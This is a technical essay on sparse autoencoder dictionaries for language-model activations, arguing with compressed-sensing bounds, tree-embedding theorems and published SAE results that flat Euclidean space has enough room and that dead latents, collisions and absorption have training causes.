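For k = 100 and N = 10⁷, k² ln N is about 161,000, well above 4,096. Defenders of hyperbolic dictionaries are therefore right that sparse recovery takes more than well-separated atoms. But the requirement grows only with the logarithm of N, so going from ten million atoms to ten billion raises it by 43%, while doubling the number of active atoms quadruples it. The difficulty comes from having many concepts active at once, and a deeper taxonomy with the same k adds little to it. This requirement is also for the worst case, and the typical case above was much milder.

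The limited evidence from trained dictionaries is consistent with this. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of what an SAE with roughly 4,000 atoms found also appeared in every larger SAE. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest widths. If wider dictionaries were running out of room, one would expect them to do worse. Still, 131,072 atoms is small compared with the widths in the argument for hyperbolic space, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from activations inside a language model.

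*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines sparsity and separation in a single stability score based on compressed sensing. The score is the share of directions that remain distinguishable in sparse combinations. Existing SAE features scored 68.2% and explained 48.8% of the variance in the activations. Hu and colleagues then increased the capacity of their own SAEs to match the amount of data, and these scored about 99.8% and explained about 99.9% of the variance in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

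They measure separation with an inner product they call non-Euclidean, but the space is still flat, because this is an ordinary inner product taken after a linear change of coordinates. Their reason for changing the inner product applies to every cosine in this debate. One can stretch a model's internal coordinates and compensate in its output weights without changing any prediction, so how perpendicular two atoms look depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

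### Trees in flat space

Nearly perpendicular directions keep concepts apart but do not put a concept near its parent. Preserving the distances in a tree is a stricter requirement, and hyperbolic space meets it better than flat space. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that the distortion from embedding a complete binary tree with n nodes in flat space grows at least as fast as √(log log n), no matter how many dimensions the space has. With Sarkar's construction in the hyperbolic plane, the distortion does not have to grow with the size of the tree.

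However, the loss grows very slowly. Jiří Matoušek proved in 1999 that every tree with n nodes embeds in Euclidean space with a distortion of at most a constant times √(log log n), if the number of dimensions is not limited. Squaring the number of nodes, from 10⁷ to 10¹⁴, raises √(ln ln n) from 1.67 to 1.86. The theorems don't specify the constants, so these numbers show how fast the distortion grows, not how large it is.

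When the number of dimensions is fixed, distortion depends more on the number of leaves. Anupam Gupta showed in 2000 that any tree with L leaves embeds in d-dimensional Euclidean space with a distortion of about L^(1/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors, and a volume argument shows that some trees need at least about L^(1/d). For ten million leaves, L^(1/(d−1)) is 3,162 in three dimensions, 5.0 in eleven and 1.004 in 4,096. The crowding that badly distorts a taxonomy on a flat map is therefore negligible in 4,096 dimensions, leaving Bourgain's slowly growing term.

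An exact solution exists if squared distance, rather than distance, has to match the length of the path through the tree. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, describe it:

1. Give every edge of the tree its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others.
2. Put the root at the origin and every other node at the sum of the directions along its path from the root.
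3. Subtract the positions of any two nodes. The edges that their paths share cancel, which leaves one unit vector for each edge on the route between them.
4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the difference equals the number of edges on that route.

In the seven-level taxonomy with ten branches per node, sibling leaves are √2 apart, and leaves in different top-level branches are √14, or 3.74, apart, compared with 14 in the tree. The embedding has a distortion of 3.74 in plain distance, but its squared distances, which are what an SAE's loss uses, match the tree distances exactly. Each leaf's position is also a sparse sum of seven directions, so an SAE with one atom per edge would reconstruct it with k = 7.

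The taxonomy has 11,111,110 edges, so giving each one its own perpendicular direction would take 11 million dimensions. Far fewer are enough if distances only need to be approximately preserved. *RAP* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a linear map into a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε² can keep all distances among n points within a factor of 1 ± ε, however many dimensions the points started with. A random map does this with high probability. Standard constants for such maps imply that 4,096 dimensions can keep every squared distance among the taxonomy's 11 million nodes within about 19%, with a typical pair off by about 2%. Even with a 19% error, every child stays closer to its parent than to its siblings, and closer to its siblings than to its cousins.

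The random map turns each edge's direction into a random direction in the smaller space. The tree embedding, like a wide dictionary, therefore relies on the many nearly perpendicular directions available in a high-dimensional space.

Liu and colleagues study the equivalent operation for hyperbolic points, which is harder. Their method keeps each point's distance from the centre and compresses only its direction. However, the effect of an error in direction depends on a factor that grows exponentially with the distances of both points from the centre, and most nodes of a tree in hyperbolic space are far from the centre.

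### How many dimensions activations use

All these counts apply to a network that uses all 4,096 of its dimensions. A defender of the volume argument can reply that activations occupy far fewer, and several recent measurements seem to support this.

Most of them estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying within the data. One popular estimator, TwoNN, divides the distance from each data point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In a plane half of these ratios exceed 1.41, while in 20 dimensions half exceed only 1.035, because the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The dimension can therefore be estimated from the distribution of the ratios. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) explains TwoNN and two related methods. Joshi and colleagues applied such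 estimators to 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions and found that the dimension usually rises towards the middle layers and then falls.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports peak TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension between 19 and 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 entries. The peak hardly changes with the number of entries. These estimates use about 1,800 activations per layer, and neighbour-based methods tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high and the sample is small.

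Intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways an activation can vary locally, and the atoms of a dictionary can span a space with many more dimensions. A winding road, for example, is one-dimensional but can pass through every part of a country. If 20 atoms are active at a time, an activation can move in only 20 independent ways until the set of active atoms changes, whether the dictionary has a thousand atoms or ten million. Superposition therefore predicts a low intrinsic dimension where nearby samples share their active atoms. The case for hyperbolic geometry would be much stronger if all the atoms had to share a flat space of 20 dimensions, because the Welch bound would then put coherence at 0.22 or more, and the uniqueness guarantee would cover at most two active atoms.

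Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, asks instead how many dimensions the rest of the model needs. The method compresses activations to k coordinates, expands them again, lets the model continue from the result, and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. In six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, staying within 5% of the original perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) took about 70% to 90% of the activation's width. Measures of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, differ by a factor of several hundred:

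| Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio (how many directions share the variance), final layer | 1.4 |
| Directions that hold 90% of the variance, final layer | 2 |
| TwoNN, according to Quemy | low teens |
| TwoNN at its peak, according to Mabrok | 19 |
| Needed to predict within 5%, final layer | about 640 |

Removing the variation along the two directions that hold 90% of the variance has almost no effect on prediction, and pushing an activation along the highest-variance directions changes the output less than pushing it in random ones. Quemy's coordinate counts are upper limits, since a better compression method might need fewer, although three different methods needed about the same number. The need for many coordinates comes mostly from rare tokens. About a third of all tokens need no more than eight coordinates, while 39% need more than 128. Very wide dictionaries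 exist largely to capture rare concepts, so the higher figure seems more relevant to them.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the requirement is about 2,500 of the 3,584 dimensions. A space of 2,500 dimensions can still hold over a million random directions if the largest cosine between any two is 0.15, and about 70 billion if it is 0.2.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, report a similar result using effective rank, which is high when activations vary about equally in many directions. Effective rank is about 90% of the full width in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and updates, but only about 60% in the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens. SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank have more dead latents, so a shortage of dimensions may well do some harm. But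 Wang and colleagues removed most of the dead latents without leaving Euclidean space. For an SAE with a million atoms trained on attention outputs, they initialized the atoms inside the subspace that the activations use and changed the optimizer, and the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives the most direct support for a small effective dimension. Guda studies 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and isolates the region of activation space closest to the direction of the predicted token. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, this region has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and it does not grow with the width of the model. However, Guda builds most of the region from the directions in which a fixed set of prompts differ, and it expands when the prompts are more varied. The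 thousands of remaining dimensions grow in number with the model, and disturbing them damages its output, so the model does use them.

### When related concepts share directions

One could also object that random directions are a poor model of a dictionary, because it is useful for a network to store related concepts close together. In the edge-by-edge embedding, two sibling leaves of the seven-level taxonomy share six of their seven directions, so the cosine between them is 6/7, or about 0.86. A dictionary with one atom per leaf would have a coherence of at least 0.86, and the classical guarantee would cover only one active atom.

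The same activations can also be described with one atom per edge. These atoms are nearly perpendicular, but each leaf then needs seven of them instead of one. A strong sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of leaves because its codes are shorter, so nearly parallel atoms can appear even in a space with plenty of room.

An encoder can also tell nearly parallel atoms apart. Garg and colleagues point out that the overlap has to be small between one concept's atom and another concept's probe, the vector that the encoder uses to detect it. They construct dictionaries in which all the atoms point in almost the same direction and linear probes still separate them. In the taxonomy, the probe for a leaf can be the direction of its last edge, multiplied by √7. Its inner product is 1 with that leaf's atom and 0 with every other leaf's atom. Using such probes requires an SAE with a separate encoder,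 unlike those of Cunningham and colleagues, which use their atoms as encoder rows. The drawback is that the probe is 2.6 times as long as the atom, so it magnifies any error in the activation along that edge by the same factor.

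## Collisions, dead latents and reconstruction error in large dictionaries

Collisions, dead latents and reconstruction error, the faults that motivate the case for hyperbolic space, do occur in wide dictionaries. It is an open question whether flat space causes them by having too little room for the atoms. Other problems can produce the same symptoms. A dictionary can have too few atoms for the concepts in the data, the training text can contain too few examples of a rare concept, and an encoder can choose the wrong atoms even when the right ones exist. Changing the geometry would not by itself fix any of these problems.

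### Dead latents

To count dead latents, researchers run an SAE on a sample of text and find the latents that never or rarely fire, but the cut-off varies. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), counts a latent as dead if it does not fire in 10 million tokens. *Beyond SAEs*, by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), uses a firing rate below one in a million, which means fewer than 20 firings in the 20 million tokens used to test language models.

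Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Width | Dead latents | Living latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 65% | about 12 million |

As width increases, the share of dead latents rises steeply, and the number of live latents also rises at every step. One would expect the dead share to rise if the space were filling up, but the number of live latents would stay level if the space were full.

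Rarity is a competing explanation for latents that appear dead. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary tends to have a latent for a concept only if the concept is common enough. For the widest SAE, the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A working latent for a concept that rare may not fire in a 10-million-token test, so it can look dead.

How many latents this affects depends on how quickly concept frequencies fall off. In a flawless dictionary of 34 million latents, with 100 active on an average token, about 5% of the latents would stay silent for 10 million tokens if the i-th most common latent fired at a rate proportional to 1/i. If the rate were proportional to 1/i^1.2, about 44% would. Nobody knows the true frequencies well enough to choose between these figures, so the 65% could include many rare latents as well as useless ones.

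Some latents are dead in a stronger sense because of how SAEs are trained. If the encoder's value for a latent falls below zero, or below the TopK cut-off, the SAE sets that latent to zero. The loss on that input then doesn't depend on the latent's atom or encoder row, so gradient descent leaves both unchanged. A latent that is set to zero on every input can therefore become active again only if changes to the rest of the SAE bring its value above the threshold.

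In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized each encoder row as a copy of its atom and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

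Choi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training several kinds of SAE on the same activations from GPT-2 small, each with 12,288 atoms. The table shows how many latents died in two of these SAEs. The TopK version uses Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss.

| Active latents per token (approximate) | Dead, ReLU with sparsity penalty | Dead, TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7,243 | 0 |
| 64 | 1,195 | 0 |
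| 128 | 119 | 0 |

Both SAEs have flat dictionaries in the same 768 dimensions. If that space had no room for 7,243 of the atoms, changing the selection rule or loss could not have made them all active. Most of the dead latents in the ReLU column also disappear when the sparsity penalty is weaker. Wang and colleagues' success with a new initialization and optimizer is further evidence that the space had room for these atoms.

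A defender of the volume argument could still reply that a latent can fire without representing anything, and that an auxiliary loss might keep useless atoms active. Testing this requires data for which the correct atoms are known.

### A test with known atoms

Choi and colleagues made synthetic activations by drawing random directions in 768 dimensions as the true atoms and adding about 60 of them together for each activation. They trained SAEs on a million of these activations, then paired each learned atom with a true one and averaged the cosine similarities. The average is 1 for perfect recovery and would be about 0.15 for two unrelated dictionaries of 12,288 random atoms.

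| True atoms | TopK | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The widest TopK SAE learned almost nothing about the true atoms, even though it had no dead latents or duplicate atoms and so scored well on the usual measures of dictionary use. This justifies the defender's suspicion about revived latents.

With the same number of atoms in the same 768 dimensions, Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered nearly all of them. This rules out the explanation that the TopK scores alone would suggest, that the space fills up somewhere between 6,000 and 9,000 atoms. ConSDL uses a dictionary as flat as the others, but has no encoder. For each input, it searches step by step for the sparse code that best fits the current atoms. It then refits the active latents without the sparsity penalty, to undo shrinkage, before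 updating the atoms. An extra penalty pushes apart similar atoms that are active together.

Overlap between atoms makes it harder for a single-pass encoder to select the right ones, but width may not be the main difficulty. If a TopK encoder used the true atoms as its rows, a rough calculation gives about 15 wrong atoms among the 60 it selected from a dictionary of 3,072, and about 20 from a dictionary of 12,288. This increase is modest compared with the collapse in the scores, which suggests that the TopK SAE fails mainly at learning the atoms.

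Choi and colleagues also varied how unevenly the concepts occur. With 12,288 atoms and equal frequencies, TopK left no latents dead. When the frequency of the i-th concept was proportional to 1/i, TopK left 1,723 dead, while ConSDL left 154 dead and still scored 0.92. The dimensions and the number of atoms didn't change, so uneven frequencies alone can cause dead latents.

The synthetic concepts have no hierarchy and occur independently. The widest dictionary in the test is about a thousand times smaller than the largest ones in use. The true atoms are unknown for real activations, so Choi and colleagues could check only whether separate training runs agree. The average cosine between matched atoms was 0.84 for ConSDL and about 0.71 for the other SAEs. ConSDL's agreement is higher, but still well below what it achieved on most of the synthetic data.

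### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error falls smoothly as dictionaries get wider. For a fixed number k of active latents, Gao and colleagues fitted it with a curve of the form

E(m) = c + a·m^(−b),

where m is the width and a, b and c are positive constants. Widening the dictionary shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves c, the floor, where it is. In their fit, the floor depends on k and not on the width. They suggest that some of each activation may be unstructured, like noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress.

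In Choi and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small, increasing k reduces reconstruction error more than increasing the width by the same factor. Their narrowest TopK SAE, with 3,072 atoms and 32 active latents (k = 32), leaves 11% of the variance unexplained. Quadrupling the width lowers this to 8%, while quadrupling k instead lowers it to 6%.

Adding atoms to a crowded dictionary cannot raise the lowest reconstruction error it can reach, because a code can always set a new atom's latent to zero. Nearly parallel atoms can even lower that error slightly, since they give the decoder a finer choice of directions. However, overlap between atoms makes the best code harder for an encoder to find and the atoms harder for people to interpret.

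One can measure the encoder's share of the error by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and searching for better codes. When Choi and colleagues did this with 3,072 synthetic atoms, the explained variance rose from 81% to 92% for TopK and from 66% to 89% for the ReLU SAE. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, readjusted only the sizes of the latents that an SAE had already selected. In a small synthetic model, this removed 91% of the squared error of an SAE with the classic penalty, and the latents grew by 22.5% on average, so shrinkage had caused most of that error.

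### Curved features that absorb latents

Error can also persist because some concepts need more than one direction to describe. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in some language models. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how such curved, multi-dimensional features affect a dictionary as it grows.

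They treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, nᵢ the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains when it is present. The best division minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

One latent can reconstruct a feature with a single direction, so a second doesn't reduce the loss further. If all features are like this, the SAE learns them in order of frequency, and N latents cover N features. But if a feature lies on a circle, adding latents lets each one cover a shorter arc more accurately, so the loss keeps falling.

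Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is curved. The balance between it and the ordinary features follows in four steps:

1. Let feature i occur in proportion to i^−(1+α), and let the curved feature's loss with n latents be n^(−β). A small β means that the loss falls slowly.
2. One more latent for the curved feature reduces the total loss by about βn^−(1+β).
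3. A latent for the D-th most common feature reduces it by D^−(1+α).
4. The best division makes these gains equal, which gives D = (n^(1+β)/β)^(1/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and 100 million latents in total, D is about 3.3 million. The simulation, which used the same α and a β well below α, found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to a single curved feature.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when every feature is curved and β is less than α. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, multiplying the number of latents by 100 multiplies the number of features found by only about 29. An interpretability researcher would see a huge dictionary that keeps missing rare concepts. Under the model's assumption that all features occupy perpendicular subspaces, these misses result entirely from minimizing the loss,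 not from a lack of room.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes and found that they could use thousands of latents on some perfectly round ones. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving early, and the SAEs did not keep adding latents. Activations in language models may well vary in strength in the same way. Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for real networks and leave the question open.

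### One atom for several concepts

Collisions, in which two concepts share an atom, are the fault that best fits the picture of an overcrowded space. Bal looked for collisions in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, he wrote eight prompts that contain it and eight that do not, took the difference between the average activations of the two sets, and found the atom closest to the resulting direction. One atom was closest for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and two others were closest for five concepts each. The same few atoms had stood out in his earlier sets of 33 and 48 concepts.

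This is weak evidence of a collision. Every direction has a nearest atom, however poor the match, and only seven of the 83 matches reached a cosine of 0.5. The atom with eight matches had cosines with magnitudes between 0.30 and 0.70, some positive and some negative. An atom that represented both astronomy and law should have a positive cosine with both. The mixed signs look more like noise, because averages over eight prompts will differ by chance along whichever directions vary most. Bal lists a flaw in the estimated directions as one possible cause and does not claim to have settled the question. The dictionary also has more than 17,000 atoms, so a shortage of atoms for 83 broad subjects seems unlikely.

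His synthetic model gives a clearer case. He trained a small network to store 32 concepts in eight dimensions, and it kept 22 of them. Some pairs ended up on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. In a well-trained SAE with 128 atoms, two pairs each had a single atom that was the best match for both concepts. That atom fired every time one concept appeared and never for the other.

Lack of room in the network played a part here, because it had to fit 22 concepts into eight dimensions. An SAE has to describe the activations that the network produces, whatever the geometry of its dictionary. The dictionary had room for a second atom pointing the other way, which would separate the pair. Such an atom may exist. Bal matched concepts to atoms by absolute cosine and kept only the best match, so he would have missed an opposite atom with a slightly lower score.

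### Several atoms for one concept

The opposite fault is redundancy, in which many atoms describe one concept. Choi and colleagues count an atom as duplicated if it belongs to a group in which every pair has a cosine above some threshold, and they average the counts over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For Pythia-160M with about 32 active latents, they found:

| Width | ReLU with sparsity penalty | TopK | Matching pursuit | ConSDL |
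|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 247 (8%) | 15 | 874 (28%) | 6 |
| 6,144 | 640 (10%) | 51 | 2,273 (37%) | 7 |
| 12,288 | 1,369 (11%) | 121 | 4,809 (39%) | 8 |

A matching-pursuit SAE picks atoms one at a time, each chosen to explain what the earlier ones left over. In every kind of SAE here, the number of duplicates grows with width, and in the first three, the share of atoms that are duplicates grows too. The largest pairwise cosine among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions is only about 0.2, so a lack of room doesn't explain why thousands of atoms have cosines of 0.6 or more.

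ConSDL's low duplicate counts come from its penalty on similar atoms. In dictionaries of 12,288 atoms with about 128 active latents, ConSDL without this penalty had 3,191 duplicates on Pythia-160M and 5,564 on CLIP, a vision model. With the penalty, it had none on Pythia-160M and one on CLIP. The penalty directly targets similar atoms, so the lower counts alone don't prove that the dictionaries got better. But explained variance on Pythia-160M stayed about the same (92% without the penalty and 93% with it), which means that the duplicates were not needed for reconstruction.

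Some near-duplicates come from feature splitting, where several narrower latents in a wider SAE replace one broad latent. Splitting can be an improvement. For example, a ConSDL atom for golden retrievers corresponds to six atoms in a dictionary four times as wide, and these respond to details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Splitting is less useful when the narrower latents divide a single feature arbitrarily.

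Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this second outcome is unavoidable for a multi-dimensional feature if too few atoms can be active at once. On the circle, for example, if only one atom is active, the best reconstruction of a point at distance 1 from the centre has an error equal to the sine of the angle between the point and the atom. Keeping this error below 0.1 requires an atom within 5.7 degrees of every point, which takes 32 atoms. Comparing areas shows that a sphere in d dimensions needs at least 2 × 10^(d−1) atoms, which is 200 in three dimensions and 200,000 in six.

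The problem disappears if enough atoms can be active together. Four atoms, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that the classic loss drives an SAE away from this solution. A point halfway between two axes needs two latents of 0.71, which add 1.41λ to the loss, while an atom pointing at it needs a single latent of 1, which adds only λ. They prove that a continuous path leads from the correct axes to a dictionary with a strictly lower loss, and that descent along this path produces many nearly parallel atoms.

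They also embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions and trained five common kinds of SAE on them, each with 256 atoms. In every case, tens to hundreds of atoms shared a feature that occupies only two or three dimensions. TopK was among the five, so dropping the classic penalty does not prevent this fragmentation. The proof considers points at a fixed distance from the centre, and the findings of Michaud and colleagues suggest that fragmentation may be milder for features whose strength varies.

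The atoms end up close together because the loss puts many of them in a small subspace, while the rest of the space stays available. This geometric cause differs from the crowding that the hyperbolic argument describes. To address it, Dalili and Mahdavi keep the space flat and replace single atoms with small groups that switch on together, each group spanning a subspace. They report less splitting and absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

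### Elephants and animals

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, and a more specific latent fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described this problem. According to Bal's summary of the paper, the sparsity objective causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy, and changing the width or sparsity level does not fix it.

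For example, every elephant is an animal, so "elephant" never occurs without "animal". Suppose the network uses a direction *a* for "animal" and a perpendicular direction *e* for whatever is specific to elephants, both of length 1. Its activation is *a* + *e* for elephants and *a* for other animals. The network can have thousands of other, unused dimensions.

Suppose an SAE has a single atom and half of the animals in the data are elephants. An atom along a reconstructs the other animals perfectly but misses all of e on elephants, so the average squared error is 0.5. An atom along 0.85a + 0.53e lowers the average error to 0.19, but the latent for "animal" then contains some "elephant". *Feature Hedging* calls this mixing of correlated features in narrow SAEs "hedging". It is a collision caused by having too few atoms, even though the space has room for more.

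Now give the SAE a second atom. Two dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly:

| | Atoms a and e | Atoms a and f = (a + e)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for other animals | 1 on a | 1 on a |
| Code for elephants | 1 on a, 1 on e | 1.41 on f |
| Penalty for elephants | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Coherence | 0 | 0.71 |

A person would want the dictionary on the left, because its "animal" latent fires on every animal. The dictionary on the right has a loss that is 0.59λ lower on every elephant, but its "animal" latent doesn't fire on elephants. Training a TopK SAE also favors the dictionary on the right, even without λ, because its code for an elephant uses one active latent instead of two, which leaves a slot free for another latent.

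An encoder can do this in a single pass. If the row for the "animal" latent is a − e, its inner product with the input is 1 for other animals and 0 for elephants. If the row for f is √2·e, the inner product is 0 for other animals and 1.41 for elephants. Training can therefore reach the absorbing dictionary with an ordinary encoder whose rows differ from the atoms.

Absorption of this kind can occur without crowding. The example uses only two perpendicular directions, and adding dimensions would leave every number in the table unchanged. Absorption can still look like crowding because it occurs only when the dictionary is wide enough to give "elephant" its own atom, affects parents and children in a hierarchy, and raises the coherence. Curving the dictionary's space would help only if it also changed the penalty for activating "animal" and "elephant" together.

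### Telling a geometric cause from a training cause

Under-training can look like a lack of room. Bal trained a network to store 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, enough for each concept to have its own. When each concept was present in only 1% of the inputs, about 82% of the concepts appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. At 1,500 steps, the rare concepts had received too few updates. Training for longer would also be a useful check for an SAE, because a fault that keeps shrinking with more training cannot come from a shortage of space.

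If the problem is a lack of room, the number of dimensions should also matter. One could test this by generating activations from the same tree of concepts, with the same frequencies, in 256, 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, and training identical SAEs on each version. The larger spaces hold many more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so faults caused by crowding should drop sharply, while absorption should stay about the same.

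Frequency is the hardest factor to separate from crowding. Concepts deep in a hierarchy have many close neighbours, as emphasised in the volume argument, but they are also rare. Either property could therefore explain a finding that collisions and dead latents cluster among the most specific concepts. An experimenter can separate the two by oversampling specific concepts, so that a breed of dog appears in the training data as often as "animal" does. Most of the collisions and dead latents among these concepts should then disappear if rarity is the cause, whereas the concepts should still collide if the cause is crowding.

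A direct comparison of geometries would have to use the same width, k, training data, selection rule, auxiliary loss and tuning effort for both SAEs, and give the Euclidean SAE any extra penalty that the hyperbolic one receives. Bansal and Benton's rerun of the WordNet experiment shows how much a weak Euclidean baseline can exaggerate a hyperbolic advantage. The same could easily happen with SAEs. On GPT-2 small, the ReLU SAE had 7,243 dead latents, while the TopK SAE, which also had an auxiliary loss, had none.

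## Concept hierarchies and Euclidean dictionaries that represent them

The argument for hyperbolic dictionaries assumes that concepts form branching hierarchies inside a network. Language models seem to encode some hierarchies, but they can do so with ordinary vectors in flat space. Researchers have also built several kinds of SAE that represent hierarchy without curvature.

### Refinements at right angles

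*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model's output vocabulary encodes categories. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with a fixed vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. The paper defines a concept's vector by its effect on these scores. Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing unrelated properties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains that the same vector also serves as a membership test. Ideally, its inner product is the same positive number with the vector for every animal and zero with the vector for anything else.

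A right angle between parent and refinement follows from this test:

1. Let *a* be the vector for "animal", scaled so that *a* · *a* equals the value *c* that the test gives for animals.
2. Let *b* be the vector for "bird". Every bird is fully an animal, so *a* · *b* is also *c*.
3. The difference *b* − *a* contains whatever is specific to birds. Its inner product with *a* is *c* − *c* = 0, so it is perpendicular to *a*.

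The same reasoning applies to steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's output. A vector that moves "fish" to "bird" should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the word is an animal, so it is also perpendicular to *a*.

Park and colleagues prove that if steering can produce any set of probabilities over k sibling concepts, their k vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. Suppose instead that the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line with "bird" in the middle. The score for "bird" would always fall between the other two, so no activation could make it the most likely.

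In this picture, the vector for a specific concept is a sum of perpendicular refinements, one for each step down from the root. This is essentially the edge-by-edge tree embedding. In a large taxonomy, the refinements can only be nearly perpendicular.

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. For Gemma-2B, they compared the cosines between these vectors with the concepts' distances in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a control, and report that the predicted right angles hold across the hierarchy.

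*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, disputes what this means. It argues that the same right angles and simplices appear practically everywhere, including where there is no hierarchy. A simple case supports the objection. Suppose 100 unrelated words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, the "parent" is the average of all 100, and the "child" is the average of any 10. The parent's inner products with itself and with the child are both 1/100, so the difference between the child and the parent is perpendicular to the parent, even though the words have nothing in common.

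Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, so the example does not refute their result, but it does show that nested word lists alone can produce right angles. A stricter test would apply the parent's vector to words left out of its estimate. A vector for "animal" should give a high value for a new animal word, whereas the average of 100 random words would give roughly zero for another random word.

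The evidence also comes from a part of the model where researchers seldom train SAEs. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Park and colleagues cover only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, which excludes relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The 2026 paper also uses linear methods, but it studies intermediate layers and names longer than one token.

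### Hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation for hierarchical geometry. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and embeddings learned from such statistics inherit the hierarchy. They measure co-occurrence with

M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)),

where P₁₂ is the probability that two words occur together and P₁ and P₂ are their separate probabilities. M is zero for words that occur together only by chance. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between the words. For a small taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted M = 1.967·e^(−1.235d), where d is that number.

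The taxonomy has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Filling a seven-by-seven table with the fitted values and finding its eigenvectors gives the main directions along which the seven word vectors vary:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2 | 2.71 | Plants from animals |
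| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | Flower from tree, and bird from fish |

The other three eigenvalues are smaller but still positive, so vectors in flat space can have exactly these inner products, and seven dimensions are enough. Nava and Wyart prove that the order from coarse to fine holds for any regular binary tree as long as M is positive and decreases with distance.

Nava and Wyart then tested the prediction on trees of 15 nouns drawn from WordNet. The pattern appeared both in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. A model can thus acquire hierarchical geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy. However, the trees are small, and the tests covered only nouns that already form a tree. The results therefore support the claim that hierarchies exist in the vectors, but not that most of a model's concepts belong to a deep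 tree.

### The shape of a trained dictionary

An SAE's atoms could themselves be arranged hierarchically. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) treated the atoms of SAEs for Gemma-2-2b as clouds of points and measured how much each cloud varies along its 100 widest directions. The variances follow a power law, whereas those of random atoms would be about equal. In layer 12, the variance of the r-th widest direction falls roughly as r^(−0.47), so the hundredth direction has about 11% of the variance of the first. The variance falls more slowly in an early layer (exponent −0.24) and a late one (−0.25).

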